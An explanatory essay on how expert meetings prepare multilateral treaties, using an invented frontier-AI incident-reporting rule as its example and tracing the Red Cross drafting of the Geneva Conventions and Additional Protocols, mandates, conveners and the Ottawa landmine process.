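# Expert Consultations Before International Negotiations on AI Rules

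## The stages that lead to a treaty and where experts come in

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that is binding under international law on those that accept it. Formal negotiations usually follow an expert stage, in which specialists hold a series of meetings to study the subject and produce a report, a list of agreed points or a draft text. The Red Cross prepared the Geneva treaties on war victims this way, and governments have spent years on similar talks about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The same sequence is one possible way to make rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

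No single procedure governs treaty-making. The United Nations' *Rationale for the Review of the Multilateral Treaty-Making Process* (1985) opens with a complaint that Australia's foreign minister made to the UN General Assembly in the 1970s, that its methods of treaty-making were "varied, chancy, frequently experimental and often inefficient". Australia and six other states asked for a study, which led to the United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985). In it, the Secretary-General looked back over some 200 treaties from a period of less than 35 years. He thought he could generalise only that the work almost always goes through several stages, starting in a small committee, an expert group or the secretariat and ending in a body that represents the states likely to join.

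### From mandate to entry into force

| Stage | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A UN body, the parties to an existing treaty, or another convener | A decision that sets the group's task |
| Expert meetings | Government, technical and humanitarian experts, under a chair | A report, sometimes with elements |
| Draft | The chair, the convener, a secretariat or a drafting committee | Draft articles, often with a commentary |
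| Political testing | Governments in their capitals | Written comments and a revised draft |
| Diplomatic conference | Authorised representatives of states | Amendments and a text with square brackets |
| Adoption | The conference, by consensus or by vote | A final text |
| Signature | A head of state or government, a foreign minister, or someone they empower | A signed treaty that, as a rule, does not yet bind the signatory |
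| Ratification | Each government, often after its parliament has approved | An instrument deposited with the treaty's custodian |
| Entry into force | The states whose ratifications meet the treaty's conditions | A treaty that binds its parties |

In practice, the stages are less orderly than in the table. The *Multilateral Environmental Agreement Negotiator's Handbook* (2007), a manual from Finland's University of Joensuu and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), divides the process before signature into twelve phases and warns that they often overlap.

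The mandate determines whether a group may only discuss a subject, formulate elements (agreed points of substance, not yet in treaty language), or negotiate the treaty itself. Some organisations must also choose the type of instrument at this point. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, decides early whether to aim for a binding convention, a recommendation or both. Other UN negotiations have deliberately left the type of instrument open, which allows work to begin before anyone has agreed to a treaty.

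A government, a secretariat or a member of the expert group may write the first draft. The timing also varies, and the United Nations review describes two opposite practices. The ILO puts precisely worded provisions into its first questionnaire to governments. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which writes treaties on cross-border legal disputes, normally doesn't begin drafting until the experts' second meeting, because early wording can close off options that nobody has yet examined. Drafting early may also lead a group to spend its time on phrasing, but a group that waits may not discover until it starts drafting that its members meant different things.

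Political testing means finding out whether governments that did not write the draft can accept it. A secretariat circulates questionnaires or the draft, collects the replies and passes them to the drafters. Some expert groups also report each year to a larger body of government representatives, whose comments guide the next session. Skipping this step is risky because specialists can agree on a text that their own ministries will reject.

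Delegates to the diplomatic conference carry credentials, which allow them to take part and to sign the conference's Final Act. To sign the treaty itself, they need a separate document called full powers, which names the person and normally the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012). Only a head of state, a head of government or a foreign minister can sign the treaty without full powers. Experts who met earlier needed no such authority, and nothing they agreed committed their states to a treaty.

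### One rule in four forms

Take an invented rule: developers of frontier AI must tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. An expert group's *report* might deal with it like this:

Several experts observed that developers often learn of serious incidents well before governments do. Most thought prompt reporting to a national authority would help. The experts disagreed on whether near misses should count.

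The passage records opinions and leaves the disagreement standing. A reader learns what the experts discussed, but could not comply with it or break it. If the group gets further, it may agree on *elements*:

> An instrument could require developers to report serious incidents to a national authority within a set time, and could provide for states parties to share the reports.

Here the group has settled what the rule would contain. It has not settled the number of hours, the definition of an incident or the strength of the duty. *Draft articles* have to supply all three:

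> 1. Each State Party shall require any developer of a frontier AI model within its jurisdiction to report a serious incident to the national authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.
>
> 2. The national authority shall send each report to the other States Parties within seven days.
>
> 3. "Serious incident" means an event in which a frontier AI model causes death, serious injury or major damage to essential services.

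The first paragraph addresses the state, which must then make its developers comply. This is usual, because a treaty binds states and reaches companies through national law. The paragraph also uses the word "shall". *Texts*, Allan and Chasek's guide to the documents of environmental negotiations, explains that "shall" creates the strongest legal obligation, whereas "should" expresses an expectation.

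Once delegations start to amend the draft, the chair may keep a *rolling text*, a version that he or she revises after each round of comments. It grows out of what InforMEA's *Chair's text*, an entry on the UN's portal for environmental treaties, describes as a presiding officer's proposal to help a meeting reach consensus. The first two paragraphs might now read:

> 1. Each State Party [shall] [should] require [any developer] [any developer or deployer] of a frontier AI model within its jurisdiction to report a serious incident [or near miss] to the national authority within [72 hours] [15 days] [a reasonable time] of becoming aware of it [, except where national security requires otherwise].
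>
> [2. The national authority shall transmit each report to the other States Parties within seven days.]

Square brackets mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted. The brackets around all of paragraph 2 mean that at least one delegation objects to sharing reports at all. Readers cannot tell which, because drafts now seldom attribute options to states, as Allan and Chasek note. Paragraph 1 still allows 48 different versions, though it looks nearly finished, because it contains five open choices (four with two possible answers and one with three). A ban on "should" would be a quite different rule from an exception for national security, and a state might trade one for the other in a late-night session.

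None of these documents has legal standing as a draft, but they still matter, partly because delegations work from whichever text is in front of them. Parties therefore sometimes argue at length about whose version to start from. The documents can also matter decades later. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how states make and interpret treaties, allows an interpreter to consult a treaty's preparatory work when the treaty's wording is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result.

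### Consensus, votes and consent

Article 9 of the Vienna Convention contains two rules for adopting a treaty. Generally, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent. At an international conference, the default is adoption by a vote of two-thirds of the states "present and voting", unless the same majority decides to apply a different rule. Negotiators used to consensus sometimes present the first rule as the only one, as the University of Joensuu and UNEP do in their handbook.

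A treaty can win a two-thirds majority with the support of fewer than half the states present, because only votes for and against count. If 150 states attend and 60 vote in favour, 30 vote against and 60 abstain, the treaty passes with the support of 40% of those present. Some conferences guard against this by also requiring a majority of all potential voters. In this example that would be 76 votes, so the treaty would fail.

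InforMEA's *Consensus* defines consensus as adoption without a vote when no delegation makes a formal objection. The presiding officer judges the mood of the meeting, asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody objects, declares the matter decided. This is not quite unanimity, because a state may dislike a text and stay silent. But a formal objection, which InforMEA describes as a spoken or written statement, blocks the decision even if every other state is in favour.

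Many conferences try for consensus first and vote only when every effort to reach it has failed. Others have no way to vote. The conference that wrote the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states later held talks on autonomous weapons, had no rules for making decisions, so it could act only by consensus or unanimity.

The United Nations review offers evidence both for and against requiring consensus. In the committee that drafts treaties on outer space, the consensus rule may be part of the reason nobody can predict how long a treaty will take, but it also appears to speed up national acceptance afterwards. Some treaties adopted by majority vote have attracted few ratifications because many states had never really accepted the text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo, 2026) describes the choice for arms control as a balance between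 progress and the legitimacy of outcomes that everyone has agreed to.

Adoption by a majority does not bind any state by itself. The *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from the ILO's training centre (ITCILO) defines adoption as the formal act that establishes the form and content of a proposed text. Each state then decides whether to accept that text. Most multilateral treaties provide for signature first and ratification later, which gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any necessary laws. Before ratification, a signatory does not have to carry out the treaty's obligations, but it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

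Ratification at home is not enough either. A parliament may approve the treaty, but the state gives its consent internationally only when it deposits a formal instrument with the depositary, the treaty's custodian, often the UN Secretary-General. There is generally no deadline for doing so. (A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession.)

Entry into force is a further step, and the treaty itself normally sets the conditions for it, such as a minimum number of ratifications. If it sets none, every negotiating state must consent first. The wait can be long. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the agreement on biodiversity in the high seas was adopted in June 2023 and entered into force in January 2026, almost 31 months later. Some treaties never enter into force, including a set of articles adopted in Geneva in 1868 that received no ratifications,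 according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

A conference could outvote the countries where the leading AI developers work, but those countries could then stay out of the treaty, which would not bind them without their consent. If experts persuade the majority during their stage but not those few states, they achieve rather little, whatever the voting rule.

### What the experts are there to do

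An expert stage is meant to settle facts, narrow the options, build a shared vocabulary and test what governments might accept. For the invented reporting rule, engineers can establish how soon a developer is likely to notice an incident, which may rule out some of the time limits. A common definition of "near miss" would let delegations debate whether the rule should cover near misses instead of what the term means. Before any minister has taken a public position that is hard to abandon, a government expert can warn that her country would resist a 72-hour limit.

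There is some support for the idea that this saves time. The United Nations review concluded that proper preliminary studies make an organisation less likely to start treaties that it must later abandon or that drag on. The University of Joensuu and UNEP add that science can provide a common language for policy discussions. Specialists can estimate how many hours a company needs to file a report, but they cannot settle the political question of whether rival states will trust one another with the contents.

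Supporters of a treaty often suspect that expert stages serve to postpone decisions. A government that opposes a treaty but does not want to be seen blocking it can ask for another study. University of Joensuu and UNEP acknowledge that delegations may use arguments about procedure to delay discussion of substance. They also describe a panel of forest experts whose task included deciding whether to begin work on a binding treaty. Two successive forums followed the panel, and discussions were still going on in 2007. This does not prove bad faith, since governments may simply have disagreed about forests. Honest preparation and deliberate delay are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce meetings and reports.

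A timetable makes the stages easier to tell apart. Under the ILO's standard procedure, a subject goes through two annual conferences and reaches a final vote in up to 30 months. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, normally works through nine steps with no fixed length, so an observer can learn very little from a slow year there.

Delay is a special problem with frontier AI because the most capable models change within months, while even a well-structured treaty procedure typically takes two to four years to produce a finished text. Experts' conclusions about what the leading models can do could be out of date before the diplomatic conference opens. A model that is at the frontier when the experts define frontier AI may also be ordinary by the time the treaty enters into force.

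## How Red Cross expert conferences prepared the Geneva treaties

The ICRC, a private humanitarian organisation founded in Geneva in 1863, cannot make international law, but it wrote the first drafts of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians. It also wrote the first drafts of the two Additional Protocols of 1977, which added rules on bombardment, guerrilla fighters and civil wars. Both times it consulted Red Cross specialists, then government experts, then a large Red Cross conference at which governments also voted. The Swiss government invited states to a diplomatic conference only after these consultations. In the 1950s the ICRC tried a shorter process with another draft, and governments did not pursue it.

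### The 1949 Conventions

Work on the 1949 Conventions started well before the Second World War. In 1934 a Red Cross conference in Tokyo approved an ICRC draft on enemy civilians and asked the ICRC to work towards a diplomatic conference. Planners still expected such a conference in early 1939, according to the ICRC's *Tableau synoptique des differentes reunions*, a table of the preparatory meetings. The war began before the conference could meet, so there was a draft on civilians but no treaty devoted to them.

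The ICRC restarted its consultations in February 1945, before the Second World War ended. National Red Cross societies met in Geneva for nine days in the summer of 1946, and government experts met there for thirteen days in April 1947. Both groups reviewed the existing treaties on the wounded and on prisoners, and plans for a new one on civilians. The ICRC turned the results into draft conventions and submitted them to the International Conference of the Red Cross in Stockholm in August 1948.

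Governments that are party to the Geneva Conventions vote in this International Conference alongside the ICRC and the national societies, so any draft it approves has already passed a first political test. The Stockholm conference amended and approved the drafts, and the 1949 diplomatic conference worked from the amended version.

The diplomats met for nearly four months, even though they started with complete drafts. The commission on the wounded held 35 sessions, the commission on prisoners 36 and the commission on civilians 51, according to the ICRC's list of the conference records. Civilians were the only subject without an earlier convention to revise, which probably explains part of the difference. A special committee on the articles common to all four conventions held another 41 sessions.

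### The Draft Rules of 1957

The 1949 Conventions mostly protect people who have fallen into enemy hands and contain few limits on bombing. The ICRC tried to fill this gap with Draft Rules on protecting civilians from the dangers of war, which it finished in 1956. It had consulted individual specialists and Red Cross societies but had not held a conference of government experts like the one in 1947.

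Article 14 prohibited weapons, including those using radioactive agents, whose harmful effects could spread unpredictably or escape their users' control and so endanger civilians. This in effect banned nuclear weapons, though the article did not contain the word "nuclear", because nobody can confine fallout to a battlefield. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had nuclear weapons by then and relied on the threat of using them.

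The ICRC put the Draft Rules to the International Conference of the Red Cross in New Delhi in October 1957. The delegates passed them on to governments, which did almost nothing with them. Marcel Naville, a later president of the ICRC, recalled this "cool reception" when he opened the 1971 meeting of government experts. The ICRC's *Report on the Work of the Conference* (1971) reproduces his speech.

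Judging by what it did next, the ICRC concluded that it should consult government experts on a text before a Red Cross conference considered it, and that it should leave nuclear weapons out. Some specialists thought it had become too cautious. The ICRC's *Report on the Work of the Conference* (1972) records that one government expert asked why the organisation had proposed no rules on specific weapons since 1956, and wondered whether the experience had been too discouraging.

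### The Istanbul mandate

The ICRC waited until 1968 to tell governments that it was working on new drafts. That year, a UN human rights conference in Tehran adopted a resolution on armed conflicts. In December, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study, in consultation with the ICRC, whether new conventions were needed, according to the United Nations' *Respect for Human Rights in Armed Conflicts* (1972). Few diplomats knew the subject well. The historian François Bugnion, in *Adoption of the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (2018), points out that the French version of the Tehran resolution referred to a single Geneva Convention of 1949, although there are four.

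The UN could have taken over the whole project, but the ICRC said it hoped the General Assembly would wait for the results of an expert conference, and the Assembly agreed. The Assembly also had its own reports and debates sent to the ICRC's experts. In 1971, the Secretary-General's representative explained that both sides wanted to avoid two distinct legal systems, one from the UN and one from the ICRC.

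In September 1969, the International Conference of the Red Cross in Istanbul unanimously passed Resolution XIII, which asked the ICRC to propose concrete rules as soon as possible and to consult government experts about them. The new rules were to supplement existing law and leave the 1949 Conventions unchanged. According to the ICRC (2017), nobody wanted to renegotiate the Conventions because, in the polarised political climate of the time, doing so might have weakened what states had accepted in 1949.

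The steps that followed took nearly eight years.

| Date | Meeting or document | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1971 | Red Cross experts, The Hague | National Red Cross societies | A report for the government experts |
| May–June 1971 | Government experts, Geneva | Almost 200 experts from about 40 states | Partial drafts and a call for a second session |
| March 1972 | Red Cross experts, Vienna | National societies and ICRC lawyers | A close reading of the ICRC's new drafts |
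| May–June 1972 | Government experts, Geneva | More than 400 experts from 77 states | Four commission reports and 399 written proposals |
| June 1973 | Draft protocols | The ICRC | Two complete texts for governments |
| November 1973 | International Conference of the Red Cross, Tehran | Governments and Red Cross bodies | A report on the drafts for the diplomatic conference |
| 1974–1977 | Diplomatic conference, Geneva | States, with liberation movements as participants without a vote | Two Additional Protocols |

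### The government experts of 1971

Before the first meeting, the ICRC privately consulted about fifty specialists around the world. It then sent the participants eight papers, which by its own count ran to more than 800 pages in each of three languages. Some of the material was already written as draft rules, with comments on the problems and on the opinions the ICRC had collected.

The ICRC invited about forty governments, which it chose to represent the world's main legal and social systems. Naville told the meeting that inviting every government would have made discussion almost impossible. China declined. Burundi was not invited but sent two experts, and the conference let them stay. The ICRC's report for 1971 gives the number of states as 41, while its report for 1972 gives 39.

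Under the rules of procedure, the experts spoke in their personal capacity and nothing they said bound their governments. The conference could not take decisions or make recommendations, and any vote would only show what the experts thought. One expert objected that the General Assembly had explicitly hoped for recommendations. Jean Pictet, the ICRC vice-president and the conference's elected chairman, replied that the meeting must not replace a future diplomatic conference, though he wanted the experts to reach conclusions. At the end, experts from six countries submitted a resolution welcoming a second session, which Pictet put on record without a vote.

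Although the experts spoke personally, they were not independent. They were largely foreign ministry lawyers, military officers and health officials, and a lawyer from the US State Department would still have had his employer's views in mind. But speaking personally let an official try out a wording without clearing each sentence at home, and his government could disown it later. The published reports protected this freedom by attributing most opinions to "an expert", without a name or country.

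Delegations also differed greatly in size. The United States sent fifteen people, including a Harvard law professor and officers from several branches of the military. Kenya's only expert was its deputy chief medical officer, and Jordan's was the head of its dental services.

The results were uneven. The commission on the wounded and sick completed two draft protocols but barely discussed medical aircraft. The commission on civil wars spent most of its time on how to define such wars and what a protocol might contain, which left little time for guerrilla warfare. A fourth commission, on the enforcement of existing law, covered its agenda but reached no precise conclusions on some items. One expert observed that the best results had come in fields that were not markedly political.

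The ICRC also had a setback on civil wars. It had wanted parallel rules for conflicts between states and conflicts within them, but it acknowledges in *The 1977 Protocols* that the meeting ended this hope, because the participants would not give rebels the same rights and obligations as an enemy state's regular forces. Most experts preferred separate instruments, so the ICRC drafted two protocols, one for each kind of war. It therefore knew about this serious political obstacle six years before the final vote.

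### The second session in 1972

Several experts complained in 1971 that Europe had too many seats and Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few. The ICRC therefore invited every state that was expressly a party to the Geneva Conventions to the second session. Many of the 77 that came had become independent since 1949. South Africa also attended, as did Portugal, which was still fighting independence movements in Africa.

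This time the experts had complete texts to work on, because the ICRC's lawyers had written two draft protocols with commentaries between the sessions. Pictet, again in the chair, asked participants to submit their proposals as treaty wording. They did, and the second volume of the ICRC's *Report on the Work of the Conference* (1972) contains 399 numbered proposals, more than half of them from the commission on combatants, journalists and civilians.

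The rules again allowed indicative votes, now with one vote per country. The stated reason was that the ICRC had to know which views were predominant before it could write its proposals. The votes did not settle the text. In the commission on the wounded, for example, a narrow majority disliked the word "unlawful" in an article on harm to protected persons, but the word stayed because the commission could not agree on a replacement. The full conference eventually deleted it and left the ICRC with the commission's various alternatives.

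The ICRC had a good deal of control. It had called the meeting, written the papers, provided the secretariat and assigned a lawyer to help each commission's rapporteur, and its vice-president presided. It would also write the next draft, and experts disagreed about how it should do so. Some wanted it to present governments with options. Another thought the ICRC should choose a text itself and leave the compromises to the diplomats. Naville had already said in 1971 that the drafts would not necessarily offer compromises or a common denominator that everyone could easily accept. This approach tends to produce a coherent draft, but one that no government has agreed to.

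By the end of the session, many experts thought the work was ready for a diplomatic conference. Others wanted further meetings because nobody had discussed the many amendments in enough detail, but one participant warned that the project could lose momentum unless diplomats met by 1974. The ICRC chose to move ahead and consult smaller groups on unresolved technical points. It also agreed to a separate study of certain conventional weapons, which led to meetings at Lucerne and Lugano.

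### The Swiss invitation and the diplomatic conference

As a private body, the ICRC could consult states' experts but could not convene states to conclude a treaty. Switzerland, the depositary of the 1949 Conventions, could convene them. At the start of the 1972 session, a Swiss expert announced that his government was prepared to call a diplomatic conference, and the offer was repeated at the end. From then on, the experts knew that a diplomatic conference would receive their work, and roughly when.

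The ICRC published its two drafts in June 1973 and a commentary in October. Governments and Red Cross societies discussed the drafts in Tehran in November, and the ICRC prepared a report on that discussion for the diplomats. The diplomatic conference opened in Geneva in February 1974 and held one session a year through 1977. The four sessions lasted about 36 weeks in total, compared with a little over seven weeks for the two meetings of government experts.

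The ICRC no longer controlled the text, but its representatives sat in the committees and working groups as experts. Some of the government specialists also returned, including George Aldrich, who had come to the 1971 meeting from the State Department and now headed the US delegation.

### What survived and what stayed off the agenda

The draft rules protecting civilians from attack survived largely intact. Article 45 of the 1972 draft provided that civilians "shall never be made the object of attack", and Article 51 of Protocol I provides that they "shall not be the object of attack". Article 51 also contains counterparts to the draft's bans on terror attacks, indiscriminate attacks and reprisals against civilians.

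The diplomats changed the rule on proportionality more. Article 50 of the 1972 draft required commanders to refrain from an attack when the probable losses and destruction were disproportionate to the concrete military advantage they sought. Under the final text, only harm to civilians and civilian objects counts, the test is whether that harm would be "excessive", and the expected advantage must be direct as well as concrete. An officer can apply this test more easily because it specifies whose losses count, but deciding what is "excessive" still takes a great deal of judgment.

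One provision even goes back to the failed Draft Rules. They had prohibited attackers from treating several separate military targets in a populated area as a single target. The same idea appears in the 1972 draft and again in Protocol I, where it restricts the area bombing of cities. Governments had therefore not rejected everything in the Draft Rules, and the ICRC could recover parts of them once Article 14 was gone. (Protocol I also acquired a technical annex on identifying medical units and transports, which states later revised.)

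The ICRC kept nuclear weapons off the agenda. When it issued the 1973 drafts, it stated that it did not intend to deal with atomic, bacteriological or chemical warfare, since governments were handling those subjects elsewhere. Several experts had argued in 1972 for including them. One called the existing approach to weapons too timid, and others thought that protecting civilians meant little without a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

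According to Bugnion, delegates widely saw the nuclear question as one of two issues that could make the conference fail, because the United States and other nuclear powers might have refused to agree. The ICRC's decision probably saved the rest of Protocol I, but it left disputed whether a treaty on the protection of civilians covers the most destructive weapons. When the United States and Britain signed, both declared that the Protocol's new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons.

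### How Article 1 changed

The other dangerous issue was the legal status of wars of national liberation, in which a people fights a colonial or occupying power. Governments facing such wars generally treated them as internal matters. Classing them as international conflicts would make the full Geneva Conventions apply and give captured fighters a much stronger claim to be prisoners of war.

Article 1 of the ICRC's 1972 draft had two short paragraphs. The first stated that the Protocol elaborated and supplemented the four Geneva Conventions. The second applied the Protocol to the situations in Article 2 of those conventions, namely military occupation and armed conflicts between states. Neither paragraph mentioned liberation movements.

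The ICRC had ample warning that many governments would want more. In December 1971 the General Assembly had asked it to give special attention to protecting people struggling against colonial and alien domination, foreign occupation and racist regimes. At the 1972 session a very large number of experts asserted that armed struggles for self-determination were already international conflicts. The ICRC offered a separate draft declaration on the subject but left Article 1 unchanged.

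In 1972, experts also made the main counter-argument, that humanitarian law protects people regardless of which side has the better cause and can work only if both sides have the same obligations. One expert therefore rejected special provisions for conflicts with special motives. Supporters of the change could reply that they wanted protection for both sides in a liberation war, and that calling colonial territory a domestic matter was itself a political choice.

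The argument resumed at the opening ceremony in Geneva in 1974, when Mokhtar Ould Daddah, the president of Mauritania, demanded recognition for "freedom fighters". The issue dominated the first session. On 22 March a committee voted 70 to 21, with 13 abstentions, to add a new paragraph to the Protocol. The paragraph extended the Protocol to conflicts in which peoples fight colonial domination, alien occupation or racist regimes in the exercise of their right to self-determination. Its wording was nearly the same as the General Assembly's in 1971.

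Opposition had almost disappeared by 23 May 1977, when the full conference voted for Article 1 as a whole by 87 to one, with 11 abstentions. One likely reason is that Portugal's African colonies had since become independent, so the paragraph applied to fewer wars. Most Western opponents had also decided to abstain or accept it.

The final Article 1 has four paragraphs, the third of which keeps the ICRC's original text. The first repeats the duty in the 1949 Conventions to respect the rules and ensure that others respect them. The second provides that principles of humanity still protect people in cases the treaty does not cover, an idea already in Article 30 of the 1972 draft. The experts had supplied nearly all the legal material, but the fourth paragraph, which the diplomats added to cover wars of liberation, had the greatest political effect.

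### The cutting of Protocol II

Protocol II, on civil wars, fared much worse. The ICRC's draft had 47 articles and the treaty has 28. The conference's committees spent years on the draft and produced a long text of their own. In the closing weeks it became clear that many governments would not accept that text, and Pakistan submitted a much shorter version, which became the basis of the treaty.

The objections mostly concerned sovereignty. Many states, including some that had only recently become independent, feared that detailed rules would give rebels legal standing and give foreigners a reason to interfere. The ICRC had proposed an article applying the Protocol's rights and duties equally to all parties to a conflict. The final text omits that article and the detailed rules on precautions in attack, but keeps basic guarantees of humane treatment and fair trial, protection for the wounded,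 and a ban on attacking civilians.

Bugnion defends the lost principle on practical grounds, arguing that nobody can force insurgents to respect rules they see as discriminating against them. He notes that the committees had spent all or part of 77 sessions on the ICRC's draft, while the plenary committee went through Pakistan's text in six. In his account, the choice was between a short Protocol II and none, because most delegations wanted to finish after the conference's fourth session and a majority would not have supported another conference mainly about civil wars.

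This problem had also appeared at the expert stage. The refusal in 1971 to put rebels and regular forces on the same footing was one sign of it, and the 1972 report contains repeated appeals to national sovereignty and one warning against making Protocol II too detailed or "academic". The ICRC heard the objections but kept drafting well beyond what these governments would accept. Perhaps it expected to lose some articles and so asked for more than it thought it would get, though it could not control which articles would be cut.

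### Ownership, delay and politics

Both Protocols passed by consensus on 8 June 1977. Bugnion notes that they took nearly ten years to negotiate. One argument for such a long process is that it let newly independent states help shape law that others had largely written without them in 1949, so that they came to see it as their own. The ICRC's paper for the Protocols' fortieth anniversary lists "universal ownership" among their contributions to humanitarian law. The widening of the expert meetings and the number of parties both support this argument. By June 2026, 175 states had joined Protocol I and 170 Protocol II, according to the Ukrainian Red Cross' *Anniversary of the adoption of the two Additional Protocols* (2026).

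The number of parties is weaker evidence of ownership than it seems, because states evidently join humanitarian treaties that they had no part in drafting. The 1949 Conventions have even more parties, 196, and many of those countries were still colonies when diplomats wrote the Conventions. The negotiations are better evidence, since the new states changed the scope of Protocol I and accepted strict limits on how their own forces could fight. But several of them also used their influence to shorten Protocol II, which suggests that governments that see the law as their own may well want fewer rules.

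Critics can fairly call the process slow. Twenty years passed between New Delhi and the adoption of the Protocols, and in the meantime civilians in Vietnam and elsewhere had little treaty protection from bombing. The expert stage caused only part of this delay. More than a decade went by before the ICRC announced new drafts, and the diplomatic conference took over three years. The two sessions of government experts and the drafting around them took about two years, from the spring of 1971 to the summer of 1973. The second session added a year, but without it the experts would have come from only about forty states and would have left some subjects almost untouched.

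Critics are also right that the process became politicised, and this had lasting consequences. Bugnion writes that the votes of 1974 left deep wounds and links them to some states' refusal to ratify Protocol I. The United States signed Protocol I, but in 1987 President Reagan declined to send it to the Senate, partly because of the paragraph on wars of national liberation. He did ask the Senate to approve the shortened Protocol II. *From treaty to custom* (2024) connects the contested results of 1977 with a later turn away from treaties towards customary law, the rules that become binding through states' general practice. The ICRC published a large study of such rules in 2005, which the US government also criticised.

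A different expert stage might not have kept the politics out. Participants in 1972 argued about liberation wars even though the rules told them to avoid all polemical or political discussion. The ICRC might have done better to draft two or three versions of Article 1 and have the experts work out what each would mean for prisoners and for the governments holding them. Delegates in 1974 would still have disagreed, but they would have had more to start from than a declaration and an unchanged article.

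## Choosing who convenes the experts and what they are asked to do

The ICRC could draft rules for war and convene experts, but it needed the Swiss government to convene the diplomats. Frontier AI has no body with the ICRC's standing and no government with Switzerland's traditional role. Supporters of new rules must therefore choose a convener, and this choice largely determines which states can block the work and which will stay away.

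### Five kinds of convener

| Convener | Who can block it | Who tends to stay away | Who pays | Who holds the pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral humanitarian body | Nobody can stop it drafting, but governments can ignore the draft | Governments that think the subject lies outside its field | The body, from its donors' contributions | Its own lawyers |
| UN General Assembly process | No single state, since a vote can launch it | Powerful states that lost the vote | UN members, through the UN budget | An elected chair, with the UN Secretariat |
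| Treaty body that decides by consensus | Any party | Few states, since each has a veto | The parties, through their dues | A chair, whose text any party can refuse |
| Regional organisation | Its members, under its own rules | Most states outside the region | Its members | Its secretariat or a committee |
| Coalition of willing states | Nobody outside it | States that reject its aim | The governments that host meetings | A government that volunteers |

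The General Assembly can start a worldwide process over the objections of major powers. In December 2016 it voted for negotiations on a ban on nuclear weapons, and a conference adopted the treaty only seven months later. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) counts the treaty among three successes achieved outside consensus forums, but the treaty does not bind any nuclear-armed state because none has joined.

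Major powers attend consensus bodies partly because they can block decisions there. In March 2022, Russia refused to adopt the agenda for talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, saying its representatives could not travel to Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch, delegates spent two of the five days on procedure and had to meet informally for the other three.

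A state's support for consensus also depends on the subject. In 1997 the United States wanted to discuss landmines in the Conference on Disarmament, which had 61 members and decided by consensus, because Russia and China belonged to it. Many non-aligned states objected, and the conference adopted an agenda that did not mention a landmine ban, as Walkling reported in *111 States Consider Draft Treaty Banning Anti-Personnel Landmines* (1997).

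Regional organisations can invite outsiders, but they do not reach all regions equally. No African state helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

Funding also affects the timetable. A treaty body may lose meeting days if its parties fall behind on their dues, whereas a willing host can pay for a conference within months. But the host then usually has a large say in the date, the chair and the guest list.

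### What a mandate contains

A mandate has five parts: a verb, a scope, an end date, a decision rule and an instruction about what happens to the product. The verb gets the most attention. For the invented rule on reporting AI incidents, the weakest version might read:

> The group shall discuss the reporting of serious incidents involving frontier AI models.

The group fulfils this mandate by meeting. Its chair may write a summary, but the members do not have to agree on anything. A stronger mandate requires some agreed substance:

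> The group shall formulate elements of a possible instrument on the reporting of serious incidents and submit them to the Conference in November 2028.

Now the members must return with shared points, though the word "possible" allows any of them to maintain that no instrument is necessary. "Elaborate" goes further:

> The group shall draft an instrument on reporting serious incidents and submit it, with a recommendation on its legal nature, to the Conference in November 2028.

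This group owes the Conference a full text. It could still turn out to be a political declaration, and nobody has promised to adopt it. Only the last version commits states to work on a treaty:

> The Conference shall negotiate a legally binding instrument on the reporting of serious incidents, with a view to adopting it by 15 December 2028. If it cannot reach consensus, it shall decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

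Even here, "with a view to" sets an aim and does not guarantee a result.

These distinctions are diplomatic conventions, and the words after the verb can override them. In 2021 the CCW's parties told their expert group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", which Human Rights Watch regarded as a weak discussion mandate. In November 2026 they agreed that the group would elaborate an instrument within two years and make recommendations on its legal nature, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners had wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Under the agreed mandate, a state can help write the text for two years and then argue that it should not be binding.

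The scope of the mandate determines what the experts may leave out. If a mandate on "frontier AI models" does not mention military models, the group may well spend its first session arguing about whether to include them. A narrow scope avoids this, but supporters of a wider treaty may find it hard to reintroduce the excluded subjects later.

An end date gives a stalling state a reason to bargain if a majority can decide, because that state risks being outvoted. But if everyone must agree, it can wait, and supporters will be tempted to weaken the text as the deadline approaches.

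The mandate should also name the body that receives the experts' work and specify what that body must do with it. An instruction to "report to the Conference" leaves the Conference free to take note of the text without acting on it. An instruction to open negotiations on the basis of the text is much harder to ignore.

### The Ottawa process

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the best-known product of a coalition. In May 1996 a CCW review conference tightened the existing rules on mines but did not ban them, although more than 40 states already supported a ban. Canada invited the supporters to an October conference in Ottawa, which 50 states attended as full participants and 24 as observers.

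In his closing speech, Canadian foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. Maslen and Herby, two ICRC staff members who later took part in the negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that the governments in the room had not expected this. Nobody had voted on a mandate. Axworthy had set only the goal of a treaty and a deadline, and other governments worked out the rest as they went along.

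Austria took on the drafting and circulated a first version within weeks, borrowing from the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In December the General Assembly urged states to pursue a binding ban, by more than 150 votes to none, with ten abstentions. The resolution gave the coalition political support but did not put the UN in charge.

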